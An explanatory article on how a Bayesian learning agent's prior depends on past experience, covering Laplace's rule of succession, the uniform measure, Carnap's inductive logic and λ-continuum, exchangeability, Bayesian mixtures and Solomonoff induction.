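# How much a learning agent's prior must depend on past experience

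## What a prior is, and two ways it can depend on experience

In statistics and machine learning, a prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to possible observations, or to hypotheses about their source, before it takes a given body of data into account. The agent may be a person, a computer program or a robot. It then uses the data and the rules of probability theory to revise the prior into a new set of probabilities, called the posterior. This is known as Bayesian reasoning, after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1764.

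The rules determine how to get from a prior to a posterior, but not which prior to start with. The choice of prior can determine whether an agent is able to learn a wide class of patterns or learns nothing from any amount of data. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have therefore long asked how much a prior must contain at the outset and how much can come from experience.

### Probabilities for whole sequences

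The simplest setting for the question is predicting a sequence of bits, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes as the basic problem of inductive learning. An agent has observed some zeros and ones and must give a probability for the next bit. The bits might record whether it rained each day, or the colours of balls from an urn. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that classification, regression and similar tasks can also be framed as sequence prediction, because studying past data is useful for what it implies about future data.

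A prior for this problem gives a probability P(h) to every finite sequence of bits h. The empty sequence has probability 1, and the probability of any other sequence is constrained by the rule that P(h) = P(h0) + P(h1), where h0 and h1 are h followed by a 0 or a 1. For example, if a prior gives 1/3 each to 11 and 00, and 1/6 each to 10 and 01, the probability that the first bit is 1 is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

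Conditioning on data means discarding every sequence that disagrees with the data and rescaling the rest so that they again sum to 1. For the next bit, this comes down to a ratio of two sequence probabilities:

P(next bit is 1, given h) = P(h1) / P(h)

In the example, the probability of a second 1 after a first is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. A single observation raises the prediction from 1/2 to 2/3.

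The calculation also works in reverse, from next-bit predictions to the probability of a whole sequence. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each taken given the bits before it. In the blog post *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) considers a program that has seen R red balls and W white ones and gives the next ball a probability of (R + 1)/(R + W + 2) of being red. This formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which also generates the two-bit example above. For the sequence red, white, white, red, red, the program's successive probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, and their product is 1/60. Repeating this for every sequence of ten balls gives a table of 1,024 probabilities, which determines every prediction the program would make over ten draws. Fortini and Petrone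 (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, state the general result that a complete rule for next-step predictions determines exactly one probability law for the whole sequence.

Textbooks more often begin with a prior over hypotheses, such as the possible proportions of white balls in an urn. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, and a weighted sum over the hypotheses gives a prior over sequences. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought the hypotheses were unnecessary. In *Bayesianism*, De Finetti (1974) compares two urns. One has a fixed but unknown proportion of white balls, with all proportions equally likely, and each ball goes back after it is drawn. The other starts with one white and one black ball, and each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. After n draws of which m were white, the probability of drawing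 white next is (m + 1)/(n + 2) for both urns. They therefore give the same prior over sequences of colours, even though only the first has a hidden proportion to discover.

### Learning as dependence between past and future

The table of sequence probabilities contains every ratio, so it fixes in advance how the agent will respond to every possible history. An agent that abandons a firm expectation after a hundred surprising observations does so because its prior assigned that ratio to that history from the start. As Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion under an earlier post, *Inductive Bias* (2007), "Priors don't update." The probability of the next observation changes with the data, but the table stays fixed, and it already covers cases where the agent learns how to learn. Readers replied that most of the literature speaks of "updating a prior" at each step. The arithmetic is the same either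 way, but the stricter usage makes it harder to confuse the table with the agent's current place in it.

An agent can learn from a prior only if past and future bits are dependent under the prior's table. Fortini and Petrone point out that if the prior treats all observations as independent, the probability of the next observation is the same with or without the past, so no learning takes place. A Bayesian who samples at random from a population therefore treats the observations as dependent, even though no draw physically affects another, because each draw carries information about the rest. Bits can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. Suppose the first two bits are fair coin flips and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three bits are then independent, but the first two together determine the third.

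Correlation can also be negative. If an urn is known to hold five red and five white balls, the first ball drawn is red with probability 1/2. If it is red and is not replaced, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the probability of another red falls to 4/9. Yudkowsky uses this urn to show that two people can agree in advance on the probability of red for each draw and still revise their opinions in opposite directions. The table compares this urn's prior with two others for ten balls.

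| Prior | First ball red | Red after one red | Red after three reds | First five balls all red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five red and five white, drawn without replacement | 1/2 | 4/9 | 2/7 | 1/252 |
| Laplace's rule of succession | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 1/6 |
| Colour of each ball decided by a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/32 |

Before any draw, all three agents assign a probability of one half for the first ball and for the fourth, so a reader could not tell them apart from those probabilities alone. The agents differ in their joint probabilities, as the last column shows.

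An agent with the coin prior does revise some of its beliefs. After drawing three red balls, it knows that the urn held at least three. But the draws teach it nothing about the balls still in the urn. Yudkowsky carries out the calculation for a variant in which each ball had a 1/4 chance of being red. He lists the possible contents of the urn, updates the probability of each on three red draws, and averages the chance of a fourth red over the possible remaining contents. The result is exactly 1/4, the same as before any draws.

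None of the three priors is wrong in itself. If the urn holds five balls of each colour, the falling probabilities are correct, and an agent that raised its probability of red after each red draw would predict less accurately.

### Measuring predictions in bits

Measuring how much worse requires a score. The usual choice for sequence prediction is logarithmic loss. If the agent gave probability p to the bit that then occurred, its loss is −log p. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A prediction of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit whichever outcome occurs. The loss is 2 bits if the agent gave the actual outcome probability 1/4, and zero if it gave it probability 1.

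Sterkenburg derives that the total loss on a sequence is −log P of the whole sequence. This follows from the chain rule, because logarithms turn products into sums. Suppose three reds come out in a row. Under the rule of succession, the losses are 1, 0.585 and 0.415 bits, which add up to 2, or −log2 of 1/4. The coin prior loses 3 bits on the same draws and the five-and-five urn prior loses 3.58. If the draws are red, white, red instead, the ranking reverses. The urn prior loses 2.85 bits, the coin prior still loses 3, and the rule of succession loses 3.58. The difference between two predictors' losses on the same data is the regret of one relative to the other. On three reds, an agent with the urn prior has a regret of 1.58 bits relative to an agent that follows the rule of succession.

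Such reversals are unavoidable because the probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to 1. A prior can save bits on some sequences only by giving less probability, and so a higher loss, to others. In the extreme case, it gives a sequence zero probability. If a sixth red ball comes out of the supposed five-and-five urn, the loss is infinite and the next prediction is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

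### Priors that come from earlier data

The claim that a prior depends on past experience can mean two things. It may mean that the agent's predictions change as data come in, which is conditioning, and the original table already provides for it. Or it may mean that the agent's starting table is itself a product of earlier data, as when a doctor moves to a new hospital with expectations from twenty years of practice elsewhere.

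The chain rule connects the two. Let e be the earlier data, and let an agent with prior P condition on e. Its posterior gives each later sequence d the probability P(ed)/P(e). Call this Q(d), and hand Q to a new agent as its prior. When the new agent has observed d and must predict a further sequence f, its probability is

Q(df) / Q(d) = P(edf) / P(ed)

This is what the old agent would have predicted after seeing e and then d. Under the rule of succession, if e is one red ball, the new agent starts out expecting red with probability 2/3. After seeing one red ball itself, it moves to 3/4, as the old agent does after seeing two. An observer who met only the new agent would call its initial 2/3 a prior, while one who had watched from the beginning would call it a posterior. Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian statistician, complained that the two words mislead because they are relative to the data under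 discussion. He wrote in *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) that "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior." De Finetti likewise held that initial and final probabilities differ only in the moment, and hence the state of information, to which they refer.

A prior formed from earlier data therefore always depends on a prior that came before those data. That earlier prior also determines what the data contribute. If the three agents in the table each see one red ball and use their posterior as their next prior, the agent that follows the rule of succession will lean towards red, the agent with the urn prior will lean towards white, and the agent with the coin prior will keep the prior it started with.

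A prior can depend on data without arising by strict conditioning. For example, a statistician may look at last year's results and pick a convenient distribution that roughly fits them. The chain rule does not cover that case, but the regress reappears in another form. The procedure for turning results into a prior is itself a way of generalising from data, and someone had to adopt it before the results could inform the prior.

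Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of induction. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume (1748) asked what entitles people who have been nourished by bread in the past to conclude that the next loaf will nourish them too. He argued that logic alone cannot justify this conclusion, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, he argued, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Defending such arguments by their past success is therefore circular. Hume did not advise anyone to stop making these inferences, and thought that they come from custom rather than reasoning.

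Probability theory shows where Hume's supposition is made, but it does not remove the circularity. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that empirical assumptions enter through the choice of prior. One candidate for a formal version of Hume's supposition is exchangeability, the condition that the order of the observations does not affect their probability. This condition is too weak on its own, because draws from the five-and-five urn are exchangeable even though each red makes the next less likely.

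Exchangeability is a stronger condition for infinite sequences. De Finetti proved that an exchangeable infinite sequence of bits behaves as if someone first picked a proportion θ at random and then drew each bit independently, with probability θ of a 1. The probability of two 1s in a row therefore equals the square of the probability of a single 1, plus the variance of θ. Because a variance is never negative, a first 1 can never make a second less likely. If the prior puts all its probability on one value of θ, the variance is zero, the draws are independent, and the agent learns nothing from them.

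Lindley doubted that anyone could specify a state of complete ignorance that would end the regress, with every later opinion following from it by conditioning on data. Suppose you know only that a number is a positive whole number, and you consider all values equally probable. If you group the numbers into triples with two odd members and one even (1, 3, 2, then 5, 7, 4, and so on), the chance of an even number is 1/3 in every triple, so it should be 1/3 overall. But grouping the same numbers as 2, 4, 1, then 6, 8, 3, and so on, gives 2/3. This problem does not arise for sequences of a fixed number of bits, because there are only finitely many of them and they can consistently be given equal probability. The resulting prior is the uniform measure, which gives every sequence of t bits the probability 2^-t. For ten balls, it is the coin prior in the bottom row of the table.

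## Equal probability for every continuation: why nothing is learned, 1921–1952

An agent that starts from the uniform measure will never learn anything about the bits it has yet to see, even though this prior looks like the natural one for an agent that knows nothing. The uniform measure gives all sequences of a given length the same probability, so all continuations of a given length are also equally probable, whatever the history.

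The proof is short. Let h be any history of t bits. The uniform measure gives h the probability 2^-t, and it gives h1, which is one bit longer, the probability 2^-(t+1). Therefore

P(next bit is 1, given h) = 2^-(t+1) / 2^-t = 1/2

The calculation depends only on the length of h, so the answer is 1/2 after a million ones, a million zeros, or the first million binary digits of π.

Counting the sequences explains why. There are sixteen sequences of four bits. A first bit of 1 eliminates the eight that begin with 0. A second 1 leaves four, and a third leaves 1110 and 1111. At every step, half of the remaining sequences have a 1 in the next place and half have a 0, because each sequence can be paired with one that differs from it only in that place. Past observations cannot eliminate just one of the pair, because the agent has not yet seen the place where they differ. With a million and one bits,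 a million ones eliminate all but two of the 2^1,000,001 sequences, leaving one that ends in 0 and one that ends in 1.

The same holds for longer stretches. The next ten bits have 1,024 possible sequences, each with probability 1/1,024 whatever came before, so the agent's posterior for the future is still the uniform measure. Conversely, if a prior gives each value of the next bit probability 1/2 after every history, then by the chain rule every sequence of t bits has probability (1/2)^t, so the prior is the uniform measure.

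Under logarithmic loss, an agent with this prior loses a million bits on a sequence of a million ones. An agent that follows Laplace's rule of succession gives the same sequence a probability of 1/1,000,001 and loses just under 20 bits.

### Wittgenstein's ratio and Carnap's objection

Philosophers seriously proposed this prior. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the world can be completely described by listing which elementary propositions are true and which are false. He defined the probability of a proposition q given a proposition p as the share of the truth assignments making p true that also make q true. Every assignment counts equally, so if the elementary propositions are that the first ball in a row is black, that the second is black, and so on, the definition yields the uniform measure.

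The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap quoted this definition in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) and remarked that Wittgenstein had not examined its consequences. Carnap wanted a logic of induction as exact as deductive logic. His system's basic unit is the state-description, a sentence that specifies which properties each individual has. With one property and a row of individuals, a state-description amounts to a binary sequence. Carnap gave the state-descriptions positive weights that sum to 1, then conditioned on the evidence to find the degree to which it confirms a hypothesis.

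Carnap admitted that equal weights seem natural, since before any experience there is no apparent reason to think one state-description less probable than another. He then considered 101 individuals, the first hundred of which all have a property P. The evidence holds in two state-descriptions, and the hypothesis that the last individual is also P holds in one of them, so the degree of confirmation is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if only fifty of the hundred had P, or none did. Adopting this measure, he wrote, would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future." *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic* (Kaneko 2012) traces the same rejection through Carnap's main work on the subject, *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

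Letting the weights change as evidence comes in does not rescue the measure. Carnap considered this idea, which he found in Friedrich Waismann's work, and pointed out that reweighting by the evidence yields the same degrees of confirmation as conditioning with the original weights. Equal weights stay equal when they are all multiplied by the same number. An agent with the uniform measure can therefore start learning only by dropping that prior, and no observation will give it a reason to do so.

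*Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) also lists Charles Sanders Peirce among the measure's advocates, along with John Maynard Keynes for one chapter of his book, which elsewhere stresses the need to learn from experience. The measure may have appealed partly because people confused logical independence with probabilistic independence. The sentences "the first ball is black" and "the second ball is black" are logically independent, because neither implies the other or rules it out. The uniform measure also makes them probabilistically independent, which logic does not require. Carnap's own atomic sentences are logically independent, yet he could choose weights under which one is evidence for another.

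### Equal weight for each count

Carnap instead spread the probability evenly over the possible counts first, then over the orders in which each count can occur. Four balls, each black or white, can come in sixteen orders, but there are only five possible counts of black. Each count gets a probability of 1/5, divided equally among its orders.

| Black balls among the four | Number of orders | Probability of each order, uniform measure | Probability of each order, equal weight per count |
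|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 12/60 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 3/60 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 2/60 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 3/60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 12/60 |

Suppose the first three balls are black. The two orders still possible are four blacks, with prior probability 12/60, and three blacks followed by a white, with 3/60. The probability that the fourth ball is black is therefore 12/15, or 4/5. Under the uniform measure, both orders have prior probability 1/16, so the probability is 1/2. If the first three balls are instead black, white and black, the order ending in black has prior probability 3/60 and the one ending in white has 2/60, so the fourth ball is black with probability 3/5.

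The remaining sequences still come in pairs, but the two sequences in a pair now have different probabilities. Four black balls can occur in only one order, so that sequence has a probability of 1/5. Three blacks followed by a white is one of four orders that share a probability of 1/5, so it has a probability of only 1/20. Sequences in which the balls are mostly alike belong to smaller groups, so each starts with a higher probability.

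This preference is the inductive bias of the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, reports that Carnap offered it as a replacement for the old principle that nature is uniform. Replacing a claim about the world with a rule for assigning weights removes the need to prove the claim, but Hume's question then applies to why anyone should adopt those weights. Carnap conceded in 1945 that only the definition's consequences could justify the choice, not its simplicity or anything else in the definition itself.

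Ten years later, Carnap wrote that, other things being equal, a future event is more probable the more often similar events have occurred under similar circumstances. This was the consequence that mattered most to him, and he called it the principle of learning from experience. He thought earlier authors had left it unstated because it was so obvious, and that some had therefore chosen a method that violates it.

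### Laplace's rule and exchangeability

The 4/5 is also what Laplace's rule of succession gives after three successes in three trials, and the agreement is general. With n balls there are n + 1 possible counts. A count of s blacks can occur in n!/(s!(n − s)!) orders, so each particular order has probability

s!(n − s)! / (n + 1)!

The probability that the next ball is black is the value of this expression for s + 1 blacks among n + 1 balls, divided by its value for s blacks among n. The factorials cancel and leave (s + 1)/(n + 2). This result does not depend on how many balls the agent expects to see in total. Kaneko proves that adding an individual to the language leaves the weights of the shorter descriptions unchanged.

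Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of recorded sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Critics ridiculed the figure, but Laplace had added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what regulates the days, knowledge the rule leaves out because it uses only the number of past sunrises.

Keynes had a more technical objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* reconstructs. The usual derivation of the rule assumes that the probability of the event is unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, but then gives the event a probability of 1/2 before any data. Keynes thought it contradictory to call a probability both unknown and 1/2. The objection no longer holds once we distinguish two quantities. The agent does not know θ, the long-run proportion of successes, but it can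 average over the possible values of θ to get 1/2 as its own probability for the next outcome.

De Finetti's theorem on exchangeable sequences shows how Carnap's two measures are related. Both are exchangeable, since neither depends on the order of the balls, so each corresponds to a distribution over θ. The rule of succession spreads the probability evenly between 0 and 1, while the uniform measure puts all the probability on θ = 1/2. An agent with the uniform measure is therefore certain, before it has seen anything, that the bits behave like tosses of a fair coin.

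Carnap called exchangeability symmetry, and argued for it because he thought logic should treat all individuals alike. If the evidence is that objects a and b have a property, and it includes nothing about c and d, then it must support the prediction that c has the property exactly as much as the prediction that d does. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had stated the same condition in 1924. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap had read the passage and taken notes on it, then forgotten it. Symmetry alone does not ensure learning, because the uniform measure, under which nothing is learned, is also symmetric.

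### How much data a prior is worth

Carnap soon found that infinitely many priors satisfy his principle of learning from experience. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he arranged them, together with the uniform measure as a limiting case, along a line with a single parameter, λ. Suppose there are k kinds of outcome and the agent has made n observations, n_i of them of kind i. The probability that the next one is of kind i is

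(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

Kaneko explains the formula as a weighted average of the observed frequency n_i/n, with weight n, and 1/k, the kind's share if all kinds were equally probable, with weight λ. The prior therefore counts for as much as λ observations. If an agent has seen ten ones in ten binary trials, its probability for another one depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Probability of a one after ten ones | Unbroken run of ones needed to reach 9/10 |
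|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11/12 | 8 |
| 20 | 2/3 | 80 |
| Without limit | 1/2 | No run is long enough |

At λ = 0 the agent's prediction equals the observed frequency. After seeing a single 1, it is certain that the next bit will be 1, and its loss is infinite if the bit is 0. Carnap thought it hardly acceptable to be certain, after three cases of the same kind, that the fourth will match. With two kinds of outcome, λ = 2 gives the rule of succession. As λ grows without limit, the formula approaches the uniform measure.

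The phrase "worth λ observations" can be taken literally. Suppose an agent that follows the rule of succession has seen nine ones and nine zeros. If it then sees n more bits, n_1 of them ones, its probability that the next bit is a one is (n_1 + 10)/(n + 20), which is the formula for λ = 20. Part of what looks like a prior that is slow to change may therefore be experience.

No finite amount of balanced data can produce the uniform measure, because λ stays finite, and an agent with a finite λ will eventually follow a persistent frequency. If λ is two million, the probability of another one reaches 9/10 after a run of eight million ones. Equal probability for every continuation corresponds to infinite evidence that the coin is fair, so it is an odd prior for an agent with no experience.

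According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap in 1952 compared choosing an inductive method, and so a value of λ, to choosing a saw or a car, which its owner may exchange for a better one after using it for a while. He later preferred to choose λ on principle. The earlier approach is sensible as practical advice, but it does not escape Hume's circle, because an agent that changes λ after poor predictions is already relying on past performance.

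Under every positive value of λ, a general law such as "all bits are ones" also has zero probability, however many ones the agent has seen. After a million ones, an agent that follows the rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of about 0.999999 of being a one, but the probability that the next million are all ones is only about 1/2. *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996) describes this as a common criticism of the continuum from the outset. Carnap answered that the next instance is what matters in practice. Another solution is to change the prior. If an agent puts half of its probability on the law that all bits are ones and the other half on the rule of succession, the law has a probability of 11/12 after ten ones. The data can raise the law's probability only because the prior gave it a probability above zero.

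### Two kinds of ignorance

The uniform measure and the rule of succession both come from assigning equal probabilities where the agent has no reason to assign unequal ones. Keynes named this the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), though the idea is much older. The uniform measure applies the principle to individual sequences, while the rule of succession applies it to the number of ones, so they give very different probabilities. In a hundred binary trials, the probability that the number of ones falls between 40 and 60 is about 96% under the uniform measure but 21/101, or about 21%, under the rule of succession. The rule of succession also makes a hundred ones about 10^29 times as probable as any particular sequence with fifty ones, whereas the uniform measure makes them equally probable.

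Keynes knew that the principle could produce contradictions. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a book's cover is either red or not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to green, to yellow and to blue, and the total exceeds 1. Keynes proposed to apply the principle only to a finite set of alternatives that cannot be divided further. This resolves the book example, since "not red" covers many colours. For the four balls, however, the restriction favours the uniform measure, under which nothing is learned, because a count of two blacks divides into six orders, while a single order of four balls cannot be divided.

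Carnap showed that both of his measures depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. Suppose each of four balls is either blue or white. The uniform measure gives the hypothesis that all four are white a probability of 1/16, and equal weight per count gives it 1/5. If we distinguish dark blue from light blue, the number of orders rises to 81 and the number of counts to 15, so the same hypothesis gets 1/81 or 1/15, although nothing about the white balls has changed. Equal weight per count still gives different answers after three white balls are drawn. The probability that the next ball is white is 4/5 with two colours and 2/3 with three.

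His remedy was to fix in advance a single list of properties, containing every distinction the investigation will use, and to apply the principle only to that list. This restores consistency but makes the prior depend on a vocabulary. An agent with one word for blue will draw different conclusions from the same white balls than an agent with two, and the formula gives no way to choose between their vocabularies. People usually choose a vocabulary based on which distinctions have mattered in their earlier experience, so here too the prior may depend partly on past learning.

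If no prior is neutral under every description, we can still compare how much each one loses. Suppose the agent will see a million bits. If exactly half of them are ones, in no particular order, the rule of succession loses just under ten bits more than the uniform measure. If all of them are ones, the uniform measure loses about 999,980 bits more than the rule of succession. An agent able to learn a frequency therefore loses very little when there turns out to be nothing to learn. This is a better argument for Carnap's choice than any appeal to ignorance. It does not assume that nature is uniform, but it does assume that frequencies are the kind of pattern worth preparing for.

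### Patterns that depend on order

An agent with an exchangeable prior predicts the strictly alternating sequence 010101… about as poorly as random noise, even though the sequence is as regular as a string of ones. Such a prior gives the same probability to all arrangements of the same bits, so after half a million zeros and half a million ones, the agent makes the same prediction whether the bits alternated perfectly or came in a jumble. Under the rule of succession, it gives probability 1/2 to the next bit being a one.

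A different λ or distribution over θ would not help. There are about 2^999,990 arrangements of half a million zeros and half a million ones. An exchangeable prior must give them all the same probability, and these probabilities sum to at most 1, so the alternating sequence gets at most about 2^-999,990. Every agent with an exchangeable prior therefore loses at least about 999,990 bits on that sequence, at most about ten fewer than with the uniform measure. By contrast, an agent that assigned a thousandth of its probability to strict alternation would lose no more than ten bits.

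According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's later work required symmetry only where the names of the individuals have the same logical status. He made an exception for languages in which names mark positions in an order, and bits that arrive one after another fit that exception. But giving up symmetry leaves open what should replace it.

The agent can instead record whether each bit differs from the one before it, and apply the rule of succession to these records. Eleven alternating bits contain ten changes, so the agent now gives another change a probability of 11/12. It can also learn a constant sequence, which contains no changes. But it cannot learn 00110011…, where a change occurs only at every second step. Applying the same step again, to the records, would handle that sequence but not others, and in 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that any computable method of Carnap's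 kind must miss some computable pattern. Under the uniform measure, redescribing the data this way makes no difference, because relabelling sequences that all have the same probability leaves every prediction at 1/2. For any other prior, the choice of description determines which patterns the agent can learn, and an agent that is to learn several kinds must give each of them some probability at the start.

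## Bayesian mixtures and Solomonoff induction, 1960–1978

An agent can prepare for many kinds of pattern at once by dividing its starting probability among them. Let μ_1, μ_2, μ_3 and so on be possible sources of the data, each of which gives a probability to every finite sequence. Together they form the agent's hypothesis class. The class may be infinite, as long as every source has a numbered place in a list. The agent gives source number i a weight w_i greater than zero, and the weights sum to at most 1. Its prior for a sequence x is the weighted sum

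ξ(x) = w_1·μ_1(x) + w_2·μ_2(x) + w_3·μ_3(x) + …

Statisticians call ξ a Bayesian mixture. Its terms are never negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w_i·μ_i(x)

This property is dominance. If a source has a weight of 1/8, the mixture gives every sequence at least an eighth of the probability that the source gives it. Logarithms turn the factor into a difference:

−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 μ_i(x) + log2(1/w_i)

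The left side is the mixture's total loss on x. The first term on the right is the loss of an agent that relies on source i alone. The mixture's regret relative to that agent is therefore at most log2(1/w_i), or 3 bits for a weight of 1/8. Sterkenburg shows that the bound holds for every sequence, regardless of its length or how it was generated.

Preparing for more patterns therefore adds little to an agent's loss. An agent that divides its weight equally among a thousand sources loses at most ten bits more than the best of them, and with a million sources it loses at most twenty bits more. It can predict with the weighted average of the sources' predictions, without deciding which source is right. After each bit, it multiplies every source's weight by the probability that source gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This yields the same predictions as conditioning ξ directly.

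### What ten observations are worth

Suppose an agent puts 99% of its weight on the uniform measure and 1% on a source that always produces a 1, then sees ten ones. The uniform measure gives ten ones a probability of 1/1,024, so it contributes 0.99/1,024, or about 0.00097, to the mixture. "Always 1" gives them probability 1 and contributes 0.01. The posterior weight of "always 1" is therefore 0.01/0.01097, or about 0.91. The probability that the next bit is a one is 0.91 from "always 1" plus half of the remaining 0.09 from the uniform measure, or about 0.96.

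An agent that had relied on "always 1" from the start would have lost nothing. The mixture's regret relative to that agent is at most log2(100), or about 6.64 bits, even after a billion ones.

| Ones seen | Weight of "always 1" | Probability that the next bit is a one | Regret so far (bits) | Regret still possible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0 | 6.64 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 4.61 | 2.03 |
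| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 6.51 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 | 6.64 | 0.0001 |

The last two columns add up to 6.64 in every row, and this holds for mixtures in general. After earlier data e, the weight of source i is

w_i(e) = w_i·μ_i(e) / ξ(e)

The agent's posterior is again a mixture, now with these weights, so the same bound applies and the remaining regret is at most log2(1/w_i(e)). If past data multiply the true source's weight by some factor, this bound falls by the base-2 logarithm of that factor. In the example the factor is 91, so the bound falls by about 6.51 bits.

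This measures how far experience can substitute for a prior. An agent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on "always 1" and sees ten ones will from then on make the same predictions as an agent designed with a weight of 0.91. If the first agent had started with a weight of one in a million, it would have needed about thirteen more ones to reach the same point. Experience can make up for any starting weight except zero, which is the weight of "always 1" when the prior consists only of the uniform measure.

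Earlier data reduces an agent's future regret by the amount of regret the agent incurred while predicting that data. By this measure, the agent gains from experience only if its earlier predictions mattered less than its later ones. If nobody scores the first ten predictions, the agent starts the scored period with 0.13 bits of regret left to incur instead of 6.64.

Data can also lower the weight of the true source. Suppose a fair coin produces ten ones in a row, which has probability 1/1,024. The weight of the uniform measure, the true source, falls from 0.99 to 0.09, and the regret still possible relative to it rises from 0.01 bits to 3.50. But the agent lost only 6.51 bits on the ten ones, while the uniform measure lost 10. When a zero arrives, the weight of "always 1" falls to zero permanently, and the agent's total regret relative to the uniform measure is 0.01 bits. Averaged over the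 data that a source generates, the logarithm of that source's weight never falls.

### Convergence, if the class contains the source

If total regret is bounded, the predictions must improve. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a short proof for sources that generate one fixed sequence. The mixture's probability for the first n bits of the sequence can only fall as n grows, but dominance keeps it at or above the source's weight w, which is greater than zero, so it must level off. The ratio of each value to the one before it, which is the probability the mixture gives to the next bit, therefore approaches 1. Hutter also shows that the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong bits sum to at most ln(1/w) over all time, or about 4.6 for a weight of 1%.

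The proof for sources that involve chance uses a deeper theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Sterkenburg applies it to mixtures to show that if a source in the class generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge with probability 1 to the source's own probabilities. The theorem requires that every event with positive probability under the source also has positive probability under the mixture, which dominance ensures.

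The mixture's success depends mostly on the assumption that its class contains the source. Suppose the agent with the 99% and 1% weights faces a coin that gives a one nine times in ten. The agent leans towards "always 1" until the first zero, which eliminates that source, and then predicts 1/2 for ever. More data doesn't help, because neither source in its class describes a coin with this bias. If the agent had also put a thousandth of its weight on Laplace's rule of succession, it would have learned the bias.

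The regret bound needs no such assumption. On the biased coin, the agent still does at most 0.01 bits worse than the uniform measure, but that is of little use when the uniform measure itself predicts badly. Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes between a reliable prior, which finds the truth whenever the truth is in its class, and an optimal prior, which never does much worse than any predictor in a given pool.

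Both results depend on the class being countable. The rule of succession is a mixture over all proportions θ between 0 and 1, which are too many to list. No single θ has a positive weight, so the regret relative to the true θ has no fixed limit. Hutter reports that for well-behaved classes of this kind, the expected regret grows as half the logarithm of the number of observations for each unknown parameter. For a million binary observations and one parameter, this is about ten bits. The average regret per observation still goes to zero.

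### Random programs

An agent that uses a mixture must still choose which class of sources to include. The failure on the biased coin suggests choosing a very large class, and Ray Solomonoff proposed including every source that a computer can simulate. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he had joined the Zator Company full time in about 1958. Zator was a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mainly by the military. He described the idea in a 1960 report and, at greater length, in a two-part paper in 1964.

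The construction starts from a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. It reads its program one bit at a time from an input tape, writes bits that it cannot erase to an output tape, and has unlimited working memory. A fair coin toss determines each bit of the input tape. Solomonoff's prior for a sequence x, usually written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

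The tosses produce a given program of p bits with probability 2^-p. M(x) is therefore the sum of 2^-p over all programs that make the machine print x. To prevent double counting, Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, includes a program in the sum only if the machine needs the program's last bit to print all of x.

Coin tosses go in, but what comes out is far from uniform. A toy machine with only three instructions is enough to show why.

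- If the first input bit is 0, the machine copies all later input bits to the output.
- If the input starts with 10, the machine reads one more bit and repeats it for ever.
- If the input starts with 11, the machine reads one more bit and prints an alternating sequence that begins with it.

The 2,048 possible eleven-bit inputs are equally probable. The machine prints 1101000110 for only one of them, a 0 followed by those ten bits. It prints ten ones for 257 of them. One is a 0 followed by ten ones, and the other 256 begin with 101, after which the remaining eight bits make no difference. Ten ones are therefore 257 times as probable as 1101000110. After ten ones, the probability that the next bit is also a one is 513/514.

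Regular sequences get more probability because they need few instructions, which leaves most of the input free to vary. A machine that only copies its input gives the uniform measure as a special case. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* contrasts traditional scepticism about induction, which treats the history as uniformly random, with Solomonoff's approach, which treats the code behind the history as uniformly random. Solomonoff still uses the principle of indifference, but applies it to programs.

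### The same prior as a mixture

The toy machine's prior is also a Bayesian mixture. It gives a weight of 1/2 to the uniform measure and 1/8 to each of four sequences: all ones, all zeros and the two alternating sequences. The copying instruction leaves the randomness in the output, while the other instructions discard it.

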